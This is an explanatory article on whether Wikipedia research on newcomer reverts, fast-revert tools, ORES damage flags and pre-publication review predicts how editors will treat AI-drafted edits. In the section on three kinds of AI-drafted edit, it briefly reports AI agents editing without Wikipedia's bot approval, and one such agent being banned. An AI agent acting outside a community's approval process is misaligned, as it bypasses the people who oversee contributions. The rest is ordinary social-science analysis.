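# Does Wikipedia's treatment of newcomers predict how human editors review AI-drafted edits?

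## What is being compared when AI-drafted edits are likened to newcomers' edits?

Wikipedia is a free online encyclopedia that volunteers write and maintain in roughly 300 languages. Almost anyone can change almost any page, and the volunteers, called editors, decide among themselves what stays. For about two decades, researchers have studied how established editors treat newcomers, people who have recently registered an account and made few edits. They did so partly to explain why the number of active editors on the English-language edition began to fall in 2007.

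Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, the same volunteers have had to deal with text from large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI system behind chatbots. An AI-drafted edit is a contribution whose wording came largely from an LLM, whoever submits it. Like a newcomer's edit, it often comes from someone who does not know the rules, and it can be well meant but unusable. However, since March 2026 English Wikipedia has barred editors from using LLMs to write or rewrite article text, with narrow exceptions. Unlike a newcomer's clumsy paragraph, many AI-drafted edits therefore break a rule simply because of where their wording came from.

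If AI-drafted edits are like newcomers' edits, studies of newcomers can be used to predict how people will treat AI-drafted work. Judging whether the comparison holds requires some knowledge of how review works on Wikipedia, because "rejection" there can refer to several quite different events.

### What happens to an edit

Suppose a retired engineer registers an account and adds three unsourced sentences about a bridge destroyed by a flood to the article on her home town. The sentences go live as soon as she publishes them, without anyone's approval. In *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System*, Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues (2012) follow earlier research in describing this as an informal peer review, in which the community initially accepts every contribution and other editors then check it and remove what they do not want. Any editor who decides whether to keep, change or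 remove her sentences is a reviewer. Nobody assigns reviewers, and her edit may be reviewed within a minute or only after years.

A reviewer who finds the sentences inadequate can look for a source himself, reword them, or add a tag asking for a citation. He can also revert her edit, which means undoing it and restoring an earlier version of the page. Under Wikipedia's guidance in *Help:Reverting*, he should first consider whether he could improve the edit or remove only part of it, and should give his reason in the edit summary, a short note that appears in the page's history.

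How much he explains depends partly on which tool he uses. The "undo" link opens an editing window with the change already removed and space for a comment. Rollback, which only administrators and editors with a special permission have, takes one click, fills in a stock summary, and removes every consecutive edit that the last contributor made to the page. If the engineer had also corrected a date two minutes earlier, rollback would remove that correction too. According to the help page, a person may take an unexplained rollback of a good-faith edit to mean that the edit was no better than vandalism. Twinkle, an add-on with similar functions, has a separate link for reverting good-faith edits that requires a summary.

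The engineer gets a notice that someone has reverted her. What ought to follow is a custom that Wikipedians call "bold, revert, discuss", which Wikipedia's Short BRD essay reduces to a flowchart:

1. An editor makes a change without asking first.
2. Another editor objects and reverts it.
3. Both go to the talk page, the discussion page attached to the article, and work out what to do while the old version stays up.

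In this scheme, a revert is a "stop sign", but it also invites the editor to discuss the edit or improve it. The engineer writes on the talk page that the local newspaper covered the flood, the reviewer answers that citing it would be enough, she adds the citation, and the sentences go back in. If he had written in his edit summary that the passage needed a source, she could have skipped the talk page and tried again with one. They might also settle on a shorter version, or on nothing.

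This custom comes from an essay, which on Wikipedia means advice that nobody has to follow. Wikipedia's edit warring policy is binding. Under it, an editor who makes more than three reverts on one page within 24 hours can usually expect a block, and one who keeps restoring a preferred version can be blocked sooner. The policy can stop repeated reverts, but it can't make editors discuss the edit. That discussion happens only if the engineer knows that talk pages exist and the reviewer comes back to answer her; otherwise, she sees only that her work is gone.

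New articles are reviewed differently. A month and a dozen edits later, the engineer writes an article about the bridge. If she publishes it directly, it joins a list that volunteers on new pages patrol work through. There were 1,668 of these patrollers in May 2024, counting administrators. Under the procedure on Wikipedia's new pages patrol page, a patroller reads the article, checks at least some of its sources and then chooses among several outcomes. Attack pages, copyright violations and vandalism go straight to speedy deletion, in which an administrator removes the page without discussion. For most other problems, the patroller should wait at least an hour before acting, in case the author is still writing.

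After that the patroller can propose deletion, which the engineer or anyone else can halt by objecting within a week, or open a deletion discussion, which normally runs for a week before an administrator carries out the result. Gentler options are to merge the text into an existing article, cut it down to an opening sentence, or move it to a separate drafts area for more work. Deletion is harsher than a revert in practice because ordinary editors can no longer see the deleted article, whereas the author of a reverted edit can still retrieve it from the page history. For this reason, Halfaker and colleagues count the two as separate forms of rejection.

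The engineer could instead submit her article to Articles for Creation, the English Wikipedia queue in which volunteers review draft articles, mostly by newcomers, before publication rather than after. The Signpost (2018), Wikipedia's volunteer-run newspaper, describes new pages patrol as triage, whereas dialogue with the author is part of how the draft queue works. The Wikipedia editor Novem Linguae notes in *Differences between AFC and NPP reviewing* that a patroller checks an accepted draft a second time, which makes the queue the stricter route, at least on paper. The Signpost's article, published more than four years before ChatGPT, contains a now-familiar complaint that many people submit drafts expecting somebody else to finish or clean them up.

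### How newcomers learn the rules

Writing the engineer a careful explanation takes more of a reviewer's time than three sentences about a bridge justify. It is still worth doing because it can help a newcomer learn the community's rules and habits and become a regular member, a process called socialisation. Every project needs new regular members because its volunteers eventually leave.

Researchers here most often apply legitimate peripheral participation, a theory Jean Lave and Etienne Wenger developed to explain how people learn a trade or craft by joining those who practise it. Beginners start with small, low-risk tasks that are still useful, and take on a more central role as they learn the group's vocabulary and standards. "Legitimate" means that experienced members accept the beginner as a real participant. On Wikipedia, the small tasks include fixing errors and improving grammar,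 and beginners learn from other editors' feedback, according to *LLMs in Wikipedia* (Zhou, Cho and Terveen, 2025). A revert that comes with a reason can therefore teach a newcomer about sources while undoing only a few sentences of work.

The newcomer could not have looked up some of what she needs to know, because it consists of tacit norms, which are standards that experienced editors apply but the written rules do not fully state. One example is how much detail about a single bridge an article on a town can include before it looks odd. People mostly learn these norms by making mistakes and being corrected by someone more experienced.

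Zhou and colleagues, who interviewed 16 editors with experience of using LLMs on Wikipedia, argue that chatbots interrupt this path. A newcomer with a chatbot can skip the grammar fixes and begin with a complete article. The newcomer must then decide whether the article is neutral, whether its sources are real and good enough, and which parts to cut, without having learned to make those judgements through small tasks. Chatbots therefore make it easier to start contributing but harder to contribute well. Sixteen interviews are enough to make this mechanism believable, but not to show how common it is.

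### Three kinds of AI-drafted edit

Whether Wikipedia's treatment of newcomers predicts how editors review AI-drafted edits depends on who or what submits the text. The term "AI-drafted" covers at least three situations, and the comparison with newcomers fits some much better than others.

The comparison fits best when a newcomer asks a chatbot for a passage and pastes in the answer. This person has the same gaps as the engineer and may mean just as well. They can read a message on a talk page and improve or give up. One new editor whom Zhou and colleagues interviewed had read the chatbot's output several times but couldn't tell which parts didn't belong. The editor saw the problem only after another editor pointed it out, which is roughly how newcomers learned before chatbots.

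The comparison is still imperfect. A reviewer can see from the engineer's own sentences what she knows and what she has yet to learn, but a fluent page from a chatbot hides both, so the reviewer has more to check. Someone who spent a minute on a prompt may also have less to lose from a revert than someone who spent an evening in the library. They might take the revert more lightly or care less about coming back, and it is hard to predict which.

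Studies of newcomers offer little guidance about experienced editors who use an LLM and revise its output, because these editors already know the norms, have a reputation, and can defend their edits on a talk page. The veterans in the same interviews described checking the model's claims against sources and rewriting its text to suit Wikipedia's tone. One, who had edited for twenty years, said he could quickly tell what was allowed, whereas a new user would "just accept, accept, accept". If reviewers reject carefully revised work from veterans because an LLM had a part in it, they must be objecting to the AI itself rather than to inexperience.

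Some AI-drafted edits come from AI agents, systems that choose and submit contributions themselves with little human direction of each one. Wikipedia has long treated automated contributors as bots, not newcomers, and lets them edit if their operators disclose them and the community approves them. *Wikimedia Foundation* (Greig, 2026), a news report on the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, describes OpenAI agents that tried to edit pages without going through that process. Reviewers who encounter such an agent are therefore dealing with an unapproved bot. Their usual reason for patience, that the contributor may learn and stay, is weaker here because whether an agent carries a correction over from one edit to the next depends on how its operator set it up.

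However, there is usually a person behind the agent. When Wikipedia's editors banned one in 2026, its operator called the ban an overreaction, but Gizmodo reported that he also conceded he "might have suggested" the agent write about the episode. Such an operator could be a newcomer in the ordinary sense, and could learn from a revert if the explanation reached him.

Reviewers often cannot tell which of these situations they are in. In the page history, they see an account name, a block of fluent text and perhaps a short edit summary. They may treat a confused beginner as they would a bot, or accept a veteran's chatbot-assisted paragraph without suspecting that a chatbot was involved.

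### Five predictions

Halfaker and colleagues proposed that good newcomers were leaving because their edits were increasingly rejected, that software for quickly rejecting edits made this worse, and that newer editors were shut out of rule-making because the rules had become harder to change. They also drew on earlier research into personal and generic welcome messages. These ideas yield five predictions when applied to AI-drafted edits.

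1. **Reviewers reject more as the inflow grows, even if quality holds.** Reviewing time is limited, and a community with plenty of contributions can afford to lose some good ones along with the bad. The condition about quality is what makes this hard to test. If the incoming text is simply getting worse, more rejection only means that review is working.

2. **Fast tools and flags raise rejection and reduce discussion.** A flag is a mark set by software that tells reviewers an edit may be damaging or AI-written. A reviewer working through a queue of flagged edits, with one button to accept and another to reject, has little occasion to repair a sentence or to answer its author.

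3. **Rejected contributors leave.** The thought behind this is that rejection discourages people who would otherwise have gone on editing. To test it, one has to separate them from vandals and from people who were only ever going to edit once.

4. **Rules harden, and established members set them.** Habits turn into policies and guidelines, which editors can enforce, and these become difficult to amend, above all for recent arrivals. For AI-drafted text, the thing to look at is who writes the rules on LLM use and whether later arrivals manage to change them.

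5. **Personal help keeps some contributors.** A note from a human being about the engineer's bridge should do more to keep her editing than a standard welcome or a template warning.

Some of these predictions could easily hold for AI-drafted edits while others fail. Reviewers could respond to a flood of text by rejecting more of it, adopting faster tools and hardening the rules, whether people or machines sent it. The predictions about leaving and about personal help apply only if someone behind the edits can be discouraged or encouraged. That is true of a newcomer using a chatbot and possibly of an agent's operator, but it is much more doubtful for the agent itself.

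## Did reverts drive good newcomers away?

Most of the evidence that rejection drives newcomers away comes from two papers led by Aaron Halfaker. In one, he and his co-authors followed editors of all experience levels for a month after a revert and concluded that reverts do more good than harm. In the other, *The Rise and Decline*, they studied why English Wikipedia had been losing editors since 2007 and concluded that reverts had driven away many good newcomers.

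### What editors did after a revert

Halfaker, Kittur and Riedl (2011), in *Don't Bite the Newbies*, sampled 400,000 edits to English Wikipedia, no two by the same registered editor. Other editors had reverted half of these edits, for reasons other than vandalism. The researchers compared how much each person edited in the week before the sampled edit with how much they edited in each of the four weeks after.

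In the first week, activity rose by about 0.3 standard deviations among editors who were not reverted and fell by about 0.1 among those who were. A revert roughly halved the odds that someone would still be editing eight weeks later. Reverted editors with more than a year's experience caught up with their unreverted peers within two weeks, while those who had been editing for less than a month took more than four.

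The effect also depended on who did the reverting. The reverted editor's activity recovered within two weeks if the reverter was a relative beginner, but had not recovered by the end of the four weeks if the reverter had been editing for more than a year. The authors suggest that veterans may be worse at keeping up the morale of the people they revert, but allow that veterans may be better at recognising unconstructive editors and chasing them away. They could not tell which explanation was right because they had no independent judgement of the reverted edits.

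The editors who stayed improved, and the chance that their later edits would be reverted fell by about four percentage points, from a base of about 11%. Reverted editors also gained more in productivity than unreverted ones, as measured by the number of words they added and the number of later revisions those words survived. This was true even when people who had quit were included. Newcomers and editors who had previously produced little of lasting value gained most.

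Reverted editors improved partly because they became more cautious. They changed 75 to 100 fewer words per edit than the unreverted group, and a small edit gives reviewers less to object to. But caution alone would not lead people to produce more lasting text, so the authors think a revert teaches something. Some people may also have been reverted during an unusually bad week and would have improved anyway.

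This positive balance covers only four weeks. If a newcomer quits, the calculation includes the loss of a month of beginner's edits but not the years of work she might have done as a regular. Reverts could therefore have a net benefit within a month and still leave Wikipedia with too few editors later.

### Grading newcomers without knowing the year

Reviewers might have been rejecting more newcomers because the newcomers were getting worse. To test this, Halfaker and colleagues drew a random sample of 100 newcomers from each half-year between 2001 and 2011. Two researchers and three Wikipedians graded each newcomer on their first session, a run of edits each made less than an hour after the last. The grading software hid the dates so that the graders could not judge the early years more leniently.

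Graders sorted the newcomers into four grades: vandals, who meant harm; bad-faith editors, who did damage for fun; good-faith editors, who were trying but had produced nothing useful; and "golden" editors, whose contributions were valuable. The graders often disagreed about the exact grade, but about 94% of their ratings matched the group's on whether a newcomer belonged in the upper two grades or the lower two. The researchers therefore merged good-faith and golden editors into one category, desirable newcomers.

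The merger made the grading more reliable but also made the category very broad. *Research:Newcomer quality*, the project's write-up on Meta-Wiki (the site where Wikimedia volunteers coordinate their work), counts people who typed "test" into an article as good-faith newcomers, along with people who added accurate information.

The share of desirable newcomers fell from 92.2% in the first half of 2005 to 79.8% a year later, then stayed fairly steady. Editor numbers did not begin to fall until 2007, so worsening intentions among newcomers don't explain the decline well.

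Newcomers did fare worse. Reviewers reverted 6.1% of desirable newcomers during their first session in the first half of 2006, and 18.2% a year later. Over the same year, survival (making an edit between two and six months after the first session) fell from 25.6% to 11.7% and did not recover.

These percentages come from only about 80 desirable newcomers in each half-year, so the rise in reverts is a change from about 5 people to about 14, and the fall in survival is from about 21 to about 9. Chance alone would rarely produce either change, but their sizes are uncertain. A 95% confidence interval for the rise in reverts runs from about 2 to 22 percentage points. This year was also chosen because it had the largest changes. The low survival in every later year is better evidence of a real decline than the drop in this one year.

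### How much a revert changes the odds

Reverts could rise while survival fell without one causing the other. Halfaker and colleagues therefore checked whether the newcomers who left were the same people whom reviewers had reverted. They fitted a logistic regression to 1,708 desirable newcomers, which estimates how each circumstance of a first session shifts the odds of survival. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not.)

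The model starts from a number called the intercept and adds a coefficient for every circumstance that applies. The total, x, is the logarithm of the odds, and it converts into a probability as follows:

survival = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The model's intercept is −1.30. A revert lowers the total by 0.50, and the reviewer's use of a software tool for fast reverting lowers it by a further 2.16. Deletion of something the newcomer wrote lowers it by 0.80.

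| First session | x | Predicted survival |
|---|---|---|
| No rejection | −1.30 | 21% |
| Revert by hand | −1.30 − 0.50 = −1.80 | 14% |
| Revert with a tool | −1.80 − 2.16 = −3.96 | 2% |
| Deletion | −1.30 − 0.80 = −2.10 | 11% |

These figures apply to a newcomer whose other variables are all zero, so their meaning depends on what zero stands for. The paper defines the year variable as the number of years since 2001, with a coefficient of −0.59. Under that definition, about 1% of unrejected newcomers in 2006 would have survived, whereas the measured rate for all desirable newcomers was 25.6%. The variable was almost certainly rescaled so that zero stands for the average joining date, and the number of edits in the session was probably rescaled in the same way. If so, the 21% applies to someone who joined at an average time, made an average number of edits in the session and received no message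 from another editor.

The estimate for an ordinary revert is reasonably precise. It multiplies the odds of survival by an estimated 0.61, with a 95% interval from 0.43 to 0.85. The estimate for tools is very imprecise. Its coefficient has a standard error of 1.086 and a 95% interval from about −4.29 to −0.03, so a tool could multiply the odds by anything from 0.01 to 0.97. The table puts survival after a tool revert at 2%, but if the other coefficients stay as they are, it could be as low as 0.2% or as high as nearly 14%, the same as after a revert by hand.

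Halfaker and colleagues also ran the regression on 100,000 newcomers of all kinds. The tool estimate is much more precise in this sample. A tool revert multiplies the odds by about 0.51, on top of the effect of the revert itself. However, the sample includes the vandals whom the tools were built to catch, and the tools are working as intended when those vandals leave. This estimate is therefore weaker evidence about good newcomers than the less precise one.

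### Reverts without a reply

A revert might plausibly hurt more when it is made with a tool such as Huggle, a stand-alone program that shows its user a queue of suspected vandalism and lets them approve or reject each edit with one click. Huggle came into use alongside Twinkle and fully automatic bots. Among desirable newcomers whom reviewers reverted, the share who had encountered one of these tools rose from zero in 2006 to 40% by 2010.

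To see how this affected "bold, revert, discuss", Halfaker and colleagues looked for cases where an editor registered for more than 30 days reverted one registered for less, and the newer editor then posted on the article's talk page within a week. They counted how often the reverting editor posted there within the following week.

When a reverted editor started a discussion, editors who had reverted by hand replied 67% of the time in 2005 and 56% in 2010. Twinkle users replied 53% of the time on average, rollback users about 30%, and Huggle users 7%. The major bots were not programmed to reply, but 918 editors made 2,250 attempts to start a discussion after a bot reverted them.

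Twinkle also saves its users work, yet they answered almost as often as people who reverted by hand, so convenience alone does not seem to stop reviewers from replying. Huggle's queue is a likelier cause. A Twinkle user is normally already looking at the article or its history, whereas Huggle brings up the next suspicious edit from another page, and its user may never see the previous page again. Huggle users also deal with more vandals, who are less deserving of a reply. The study excluded some of these cases by ignoring talk page posts that other editors reverted within 12 hours, and the remaining vandals probably don't account for the gap between 53% and 7%.

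The authors also suspect that such tools displaced an older habit of "massaging" a clumsy contribution into something usable, but they did not measure how often reviewers rewrote newcomers' edits before and after the tools arrived.

### Rules that became harder to change

Newcomers who joined Wikipedia after 2006 also found its rules more settled. In 2005, editors proposed 217 policies and guidelines, and 27 passed. In 2006, they proposed 348, and 24 passed. From then on, about 7.5% passed each year, but the number of proposals kept falling, reaching 16 in 2011. Some editors turned to essays instead, and 22% of new essays in 2006 had begun as failed proposals.

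Existing rules also became harder to amend. Halfaker and colleagues analysed 120,535 edits to policies, guidelines and essays and found that reviewers grew more likely to revert them over the years, and were more likely to revert newer editors than more experienced ones. They estimated that the odds of a revert were about 1.3 times as high for an editor with a week's experience as for one with a year's. Both patterns were largely absent for essays, which offer advice and are not binding.

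Not all of this is necessarily obstruction. After years of argument over a rule about sources, a random change is more likely to make the rule worse, and new editors are less likely to know what the argument was about. The paper also didn't test whether rules that were harder to change made newcomers leave. Most newcomers who quit probably did so long before they thought of changing a policy, though the rules could still have affected them by giving reviewers more grounds for reverting their edits.

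### Other reasons newcomers might have left

*The Rise and Decline* states that the community's reaction to its own growth "caused, at least in part" the decline in newcomer survival. Judging by the regression, first-session reverts directly caused only a small part of that decline. Between early 2006 and early 2007, the share of desirable newcomers who were reverted in their first session rose by about 12 percentage points. A revert by hand lowers predicted survival by about 7 points. The additional reverts would therefore explain about 1 point of the 14-point fall in survival over that period if they were all made by hand, or 2 to 3 points if they were all made with tools and the central estimate for tools is right.

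This calculation leaves out deletions and anything that happened after the first session. The Signpost reported in 2011 that the proportion of edits rejected across a newcomer's first three sessions also strongly predicted leaving, so the full effect of rejection was probably larger. But other factors must have contributed too, as Halfaker and colleagues acknowledge. In their regressions, people who joined later were less likely to keep editing even if they were treated the same way.

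In the Meta-Wiki write-up, survival fell most steeply among golden newcomers, from 40.0% in the second half of 2006 to 13.2% in the first half of 2007. But rejection had risen mainly among well-meaning but unproductive newcomers, where the share with a first-session revert or deletion rose from 15.7% in 2005 to 48.6% in 2006. So the newcomers who stopped staying were mostly not the ones reviewers had started to reject. The exact figures are shaky because each half-year contained only about 40 golden newcomers, but they don't fit the simple explanation that reverts drove people away. *Kids these days* (2012), a post from Halfaker's own research group, GroupLens, was more careful than the paper and called the causal link a "working hypothesis".

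One alternative is that the encyclopedia was filling up. *The Singularity is Not Near* (Suh, Convertino and colleagues, 2009) compares Wikipedia's editors to an animal population approaching the limits of its food supply. As the easy topics run out, editors compete more for what remains, and established members tend to win. Leaving out vandalism and bots, the paper found that reverts rose from 2.9% of edits in 2005 to 5.8% in 2008, and that occasional editors had the largest share of their edits reverted. Ed Chi, a co-author, said in an interview quoted in Slashdot's *Wikipedia Approaches Its Limits* that other editors reverted about 1% of edits by the most active contributors, but 25% of those by people who edited once a month.

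Suh and colleagues say they did not measure how many easy topics were left. Halfaker found some evidence that these were running out: newcomers in 2009 were editing articles four times as long as those newcomers edited in 2004, and edits to longer articles were more likely to be rejected. *The Rise and Decline* argues that plenty of work remained, since fewer than 0.4% of articles had a "good" quality rating. That argument is weaker than it looks, because bringing a long article up to the "good" standard takes skill, while a beginner needs a short article that lacks an obvious fact.

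A better objection is that articles grow gradually, while newcomer survival more than halved in a year. Even so, longer articles could both lead to more reverts and give newcomers less reason to return. If so, the regression would overstate the harm reverts did, because it doesn't control for article length.

Later joiners may also have been less committed. The graders judged whether a newcomer's edits were well meant and useful, not whether the newcomer intended to return, so someone who corrects a footballer's date of birth and never edits again counts as golden. If more such people arrived as the site became famous, survival would fall even if editors treated newcomers perfectly, particularly among golden newcomers. This explanation fits the Meta-Wiki figures better than reverts do, although it is hard to see why casual visitors would have replaced committed ones so suddenly.

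Finally, reviewers do not revert at random. The desirable newcomers they reverted must have included a large share of those who typed "test" or added an opinion, and many of these people would have left anyway. The regression controls for the length of the first session but not for edit quality within the desirable group, so the reverts probably did not cause the whole gap between 21% and 14%.

### The same decline without the tools

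Other communities should not show the same pattern if Wikipedia's decline came from something peculiar to Wikipedia or to the internet of 2007. *Revisiting “The Rise and Decline” in a Population of Peer Production Projects* (TeBlunthuis, Shaw and Hill, 2018) repeated much of the analysis on wikis hosted by Wikia, a company whose wikis cover games, television series and many other subjects. The sample was 769 large wikis, according to *Revisiting the ‘Rise and Decline’* (2018), a summary by the researchers' group, the Community Data Science Collective.

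Most of what they could test held up. The average wiki grew for three or four years and then began to lose editors. As a wiki aged, newcomers became less likely to stay, and more of them had edits rejected. A revert in a newcomer's first session roughly halved the odds of staying, almost exactly as in the sample of all Wikipedia newcomers. Reviewers were less likely to undo changes to a wiki's rule pages by long-standing members, and more likely to undo such changes as the wiki aged.

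These wikis started in different years but declined at similar ages, so it is unlikely that Facebook or smartphones caused the declines. The Signpost reported in 2020 that most large Wikipedia language editions were also losing contributors.

TeBlunthuis and colleagues did not separate desirable newcomers from the rest, because they did not know the subjects of many of the wikis and could not read the languages of some. They had no record of deleted pages and no way to tell policies from essays. Bots had reverted so few newcomers that the estimate for tools, though negative, was too uncertain to count as a confirmation. They did not try to repeat the comparison of reply rates. They warn against drawing causal conclusions because they did not run an experiment.

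Their results confirm that reverted newcomers tend to leave, but they also make it harder to blame tools like Huggle for Wikipedia's decline. Such tools were rare or absent on Wikia, and its wikis went through the same rise and decline anyway, though the tools may well have made things worse on Wikipedia. The timing on Wikia also fits poorly with the idea that rejection was the main cause. Rejection rose in a wiki's first year, stayed level for most of its life and rose again only in the fourth year, when editor numbers were already tending to fall.

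### What to expect for AI-drafted edits

Wikipedia's record with newcomers is a better guide to how reviewers will behave than to how contributors will respond. When many newcomers arrived at once, reviewers rejected more of the well-meaning ones, even though the share of newcomers who meant well had stopped falling. The same should happen with a surge of AI-drafted text, making a usable AI-assisted paragraph less likely to be accepted in a busy year than in a quiet one. To confirm this, someone would have to grade the edits without knowing when they arrived, as Halfaker's graders did.

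Whether a contributor gets a reply will probably depend on how the reviewer found the edit. If software collects suspected AI text into a queue, for instance by scoring each edit, reply rates should be closer to the 7% among Huggle users than to the 50% or more among people who revert by hand or with Twinkle. If reviewers find the same text on pages they already look after, most should still reply to a newcomer who asks why they removed it.

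A revert should make a newcomer who pastes in a chatbot's answer less likely to stay, but the effect should be smaller than the phrase "driving newcomers away" suggests. About four in five typical desirable newcomers left even when nobody rejected their work, so gentler reviewing could keep only some of the rest. Efforts to help beginners have also had limited success. For example, Warncke-Wang, Ho and colleagues (2023) found modest gains from a special homepage for newcomers.

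Based on the evidence from 2011, the newcomers who stay should make smaller edits that other editors are more willing to keep. This is the least certain of the predictions because it assumes that the person who is reverted also does the writing. Someone who copies the reviewer's complaint into a chatbot and submits the new answer may fix that paragraph without learning anything that would improve the next one.

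The evidence is firmer for the prediction that later arrivals will struggle to change the rules on AI-drafted text, because rule pages became harder to change on both Wikipedia and Wikia. Those arrivals would include newcomers who have never written for Wikipedia without a chatbot, and these newcomers would have the most reason to want the rules changed.

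## How do flags and prior approval change what reviewers reject?

Flagging software selects the edits that most deserve reverting, so a high revert rate among flagged edits doesn't show that the flags influence reviewers. To measure that influence, researchers need to compare flagged and unflagged edits of nearly equal quality. Wikipedia's damage-scoring system creates such comparisons as a by-product.

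### From a score to a coloured flag

People make about 290,000 edits a day across all the language editions of Wikipedia. Halfaker and Geiger (2020), in *ORES*, calculate that checking them for blatant vandalism at ten a minute would take 483 hours of work every day. Halfaker's team at the Wikimedia Foundation built ORES, the Objective Revision Evaluation Service, to reduce this work. The system estimates the probability that an edit is damaging, typically in about a second.

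To train the model, volunteers looked at past edits and judged whether each was damaging and whether its author had acted in good faith. The labelling page hid who had made the edit, so that volunteers would not mark newcomers down. But the model does consider who the editor is. In one example from the paper, the estimated chance that an edit is damaging rises from 6.1% to 8.8% if its author has no account. An early version rated nearly every edit by unregistered or new editors as damaging, and the team replaced it after users complained.

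An edit is flagged when its score passes a threshold. With a threshold of about 0.3, reviewers on English Wikipedia could find three-quarters of damaging edits by checking only 12% of all edits, but only about one in five flagged edits would be damaging. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but misses more damage. On Spanish Wikipedia, a volunteer's bot called PatruBOT reverted every edit that scored above a threshold that turned out to be far too low. Editors compiled a list of its mistakes, and an administrator blocked the bot.

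Most reviewers see the scores as coloured marks on Recent Changes, a running list of the latest edits, or on their watchlists, which show changes to pages they have chosen to follow. Wikimedia Phabricator, the site where Wikipedia's developers track their work, describes what each level was meant to do in 2016:

- Yellow ("may have problems") should catch most damaging edits, with many false alarms.
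- Orange ("likely have problems") should catch about half of them, with fewer false alarms.
- Red ("very likely have problems") should catch only the most obvious 30%, with high accuracy.

Reviewers see orange and red flags by default and can turn on yellow ones. In 2024, developers added a newer score. MediaWiki's *Help:New filters for edit review/Quality and Intent Filters* describes it as predicting how likely an edit is to need reverting.

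### Edits on either side of a threshold

Suppose the threshold for an orange flag is 0.60. The retired engineer's edit about the bridge scores 0.599, and another newcomer's edit about a railway station scores 0.601. The model rates them almost equally risky, but only the station edit gets an orange flag. A single pair can't show the flag's effect, because the station edit might be worse. Over thousands of edits, though, those just above the threshold should be about as good as those just below it, so a sudden jump in reverts at the threshold must come from the flag or from something else that starts at the same score.

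In *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*, TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker (2021) applied this method, called a regression discontinuity design, to 23 language editions between January 2019 and March 2020. They studied non-bot edits with scores within 0.03 of a threshold and counted an edit as reverted if someone other than its author undid it within 48 hours.

Even within so narrow a band, edits with higher scores are slightly worse on average. The researchers therefore fitted a logistic regression that separates this gradual trend from the jump:

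log-odds of a revert = a + b × (score − threshold) + τ × flag + c × (score − threshold) × flag

Here "flag" is 1 above the threshold and 0 below it, a is the starting level for each language edition, b is the trend below the threshold, and c allows the trend to change above it. The effect of the flag is τ. The model gives these chances of a revert on English Wikipedia, with 95% credible intervals:

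| Flag | Just below the threshold | Just above |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 5.5–5.8% | 16.8–17.7% |
| Orange | 24.3–25.8% | 46.1–48.7% |
| Red | 72.1–73.5% | 79.5–81% |

A yellow flag tripled the chance of a revert, and an orange flag nearly doubled it. The red flag had less effect, perhaps because reviewers were already reverting most edits that scored just below its threshold. The red result is less reliable because bots on some Wikipedia editions automatically reverted edits that passed the same threshold.

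These effects are very large for a coloured dot, but the flags may have worked mainly by changing which edits reviewers read, rather than how harshly they judged them. Reviewers can filter the list to show only flagged edits, so an edit just below the threshold may have survived because nobody read it. The data cannot distinguish an edit that a reviewer read and accepted from one that no reviewer opened.

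There is some evidence that reviewers didn't revert edits just because they were flagged. That would have led them to revert more good edits, which other editors would have had more reason to restore. TeBlunthuis and colleagues counted how often a third editor undid a revert. For edits by people without accounts, the share of reverts undone fell slightly, from 3.08% to 2.81% at the orange threshold and from 3.33% to 2.92% at the red one. The extra reverts seem to have been about as defensible as the rest. But this is a weak test, because few people check whether a stranger's edit deserved to be reverted, and those who do may have seen the same flag.

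The doubling at the orange threshold does not mean that flags doubled the number of reverts on Wikipedia. Reviewers have limited time, and they probably took some of the time they spent on flagged edits from edits just below the line. The researchers tried to compare total reverts before and after ORES arrived, but the numbers varied too much over time to tell whether flags had changed the total.

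### Newcomers, established editors and people without accounts

Reviewers have always used clues about the author to decide which edits to check. In these data, the clues were whether the author had an account and whether a registered author had a user page, Wikipedia's version of a profile. Most committed editors create a user page early on, so its absence is a rough sign of a newcomer. The yellow flag affected these groups very differently:

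| Author of the edit | Just below the yellow threshold | Just above |
|---|---|---|
| No account | 13.5% | 19.2% |
| Any registered editor | 4.6% | 14.3% |
| Registered, no user page | 5.6% | 18.1% |
| Registered, with user page | 4.0% | 7.4% |

Without a flag, reviewers were about three times as likely to revert an edit by someone without an account as a similarly scored edit by a registered editor. The gap was much smaller when edits were flagged. The orange flag also narrowed the gap, raising the revert rate from 33.5% to 50.2% for people without accounts and from 15.5% to 44.5% for registered editors. At the red threshold, though, the flag had a slightly larger effect on people without accounts.

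TeBlunthuis and colleagues conclude that flags can make reviewing fairer because they draw attention to bad edits by people reviewers would otherwise have trusted. But the yellow flag raised the revert rate by about 12 percentage points for registered editors without a user page and by only 3 points for those with one. Much of the narrowing of the gap between registered and unregistered editors at this threshold therefore came from reviewers reverting more registered newcomers, while established editors kept most of their advantage. At the orange and red thresholds, the researchers found no clear difference between editors with and without user pages, but they had few edits to compare. Only about 1% of the edits near the orange threshold came from editors with user pages.

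The paper acknowledges that its results on fairness are mixed. One explanation it offers is that reviewers may not have been especially suspicious of people without user pages, so the flag had no unfairness to correct. Another is that the scores themselves are biased. ORES overestimates damage by newcomers and, to a greater extent, by people without accounts. *Fair multilingual vandalism detection system for Wikipedia* (2023) reports that ORES predicted damage about 20 times as often for unregistered editors as for registered ones. Some of that gap is warranted, since reviewers do revert unregistered editors more often.

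The threshold study also questions whether software should use thresholds at all, since an edit scoring 0.601 does not deserve much more scrutiny than one scoring 0.599. It favors a list sorted by risk, as in Huggle. That would remove the arbitrary jump, but Huggle's users hardly ever replied to the newcomers they reverted. The study supports the prediction that flags raise rejection, but it did not look at replies, so it does not show whether flags reduce discussion.

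### Holding edits until someone approves them

Some Wikipedias go further than flagging and hide certain edits from readers until a reviewer approves them. Their software, FlaggedRevs, holds edits based on who made them, not on a damage score. Edits by trusted users appear immediately, while edits by people with new accounts or no account wait in a queue. A reviewer can publish an edit, revert it, or correct it before publishing. On German Wikipedia, editors become trusted automatically after at least 300 edits, including at least 30 with a comment.

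*The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation* (Tran, Champion and colleagues, 2022) compared 17 Wikipedia editions in the 12 months before and after they adopted the system. Because the editions differ greatly in size, the researchers expressed each change in standard deviations of that edition's monthly figures. They tested for a sudden shift at adoption and a change in the trend afterwards.

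FlaggedRevs reduced the number of rejected edits that readers could see, as its designers intended, by about 1.8 standard deviations both for people without accounts and for registered people making their first edits. The number did not clearly change for returning registered editors, but the system publishes most of their work automatically.

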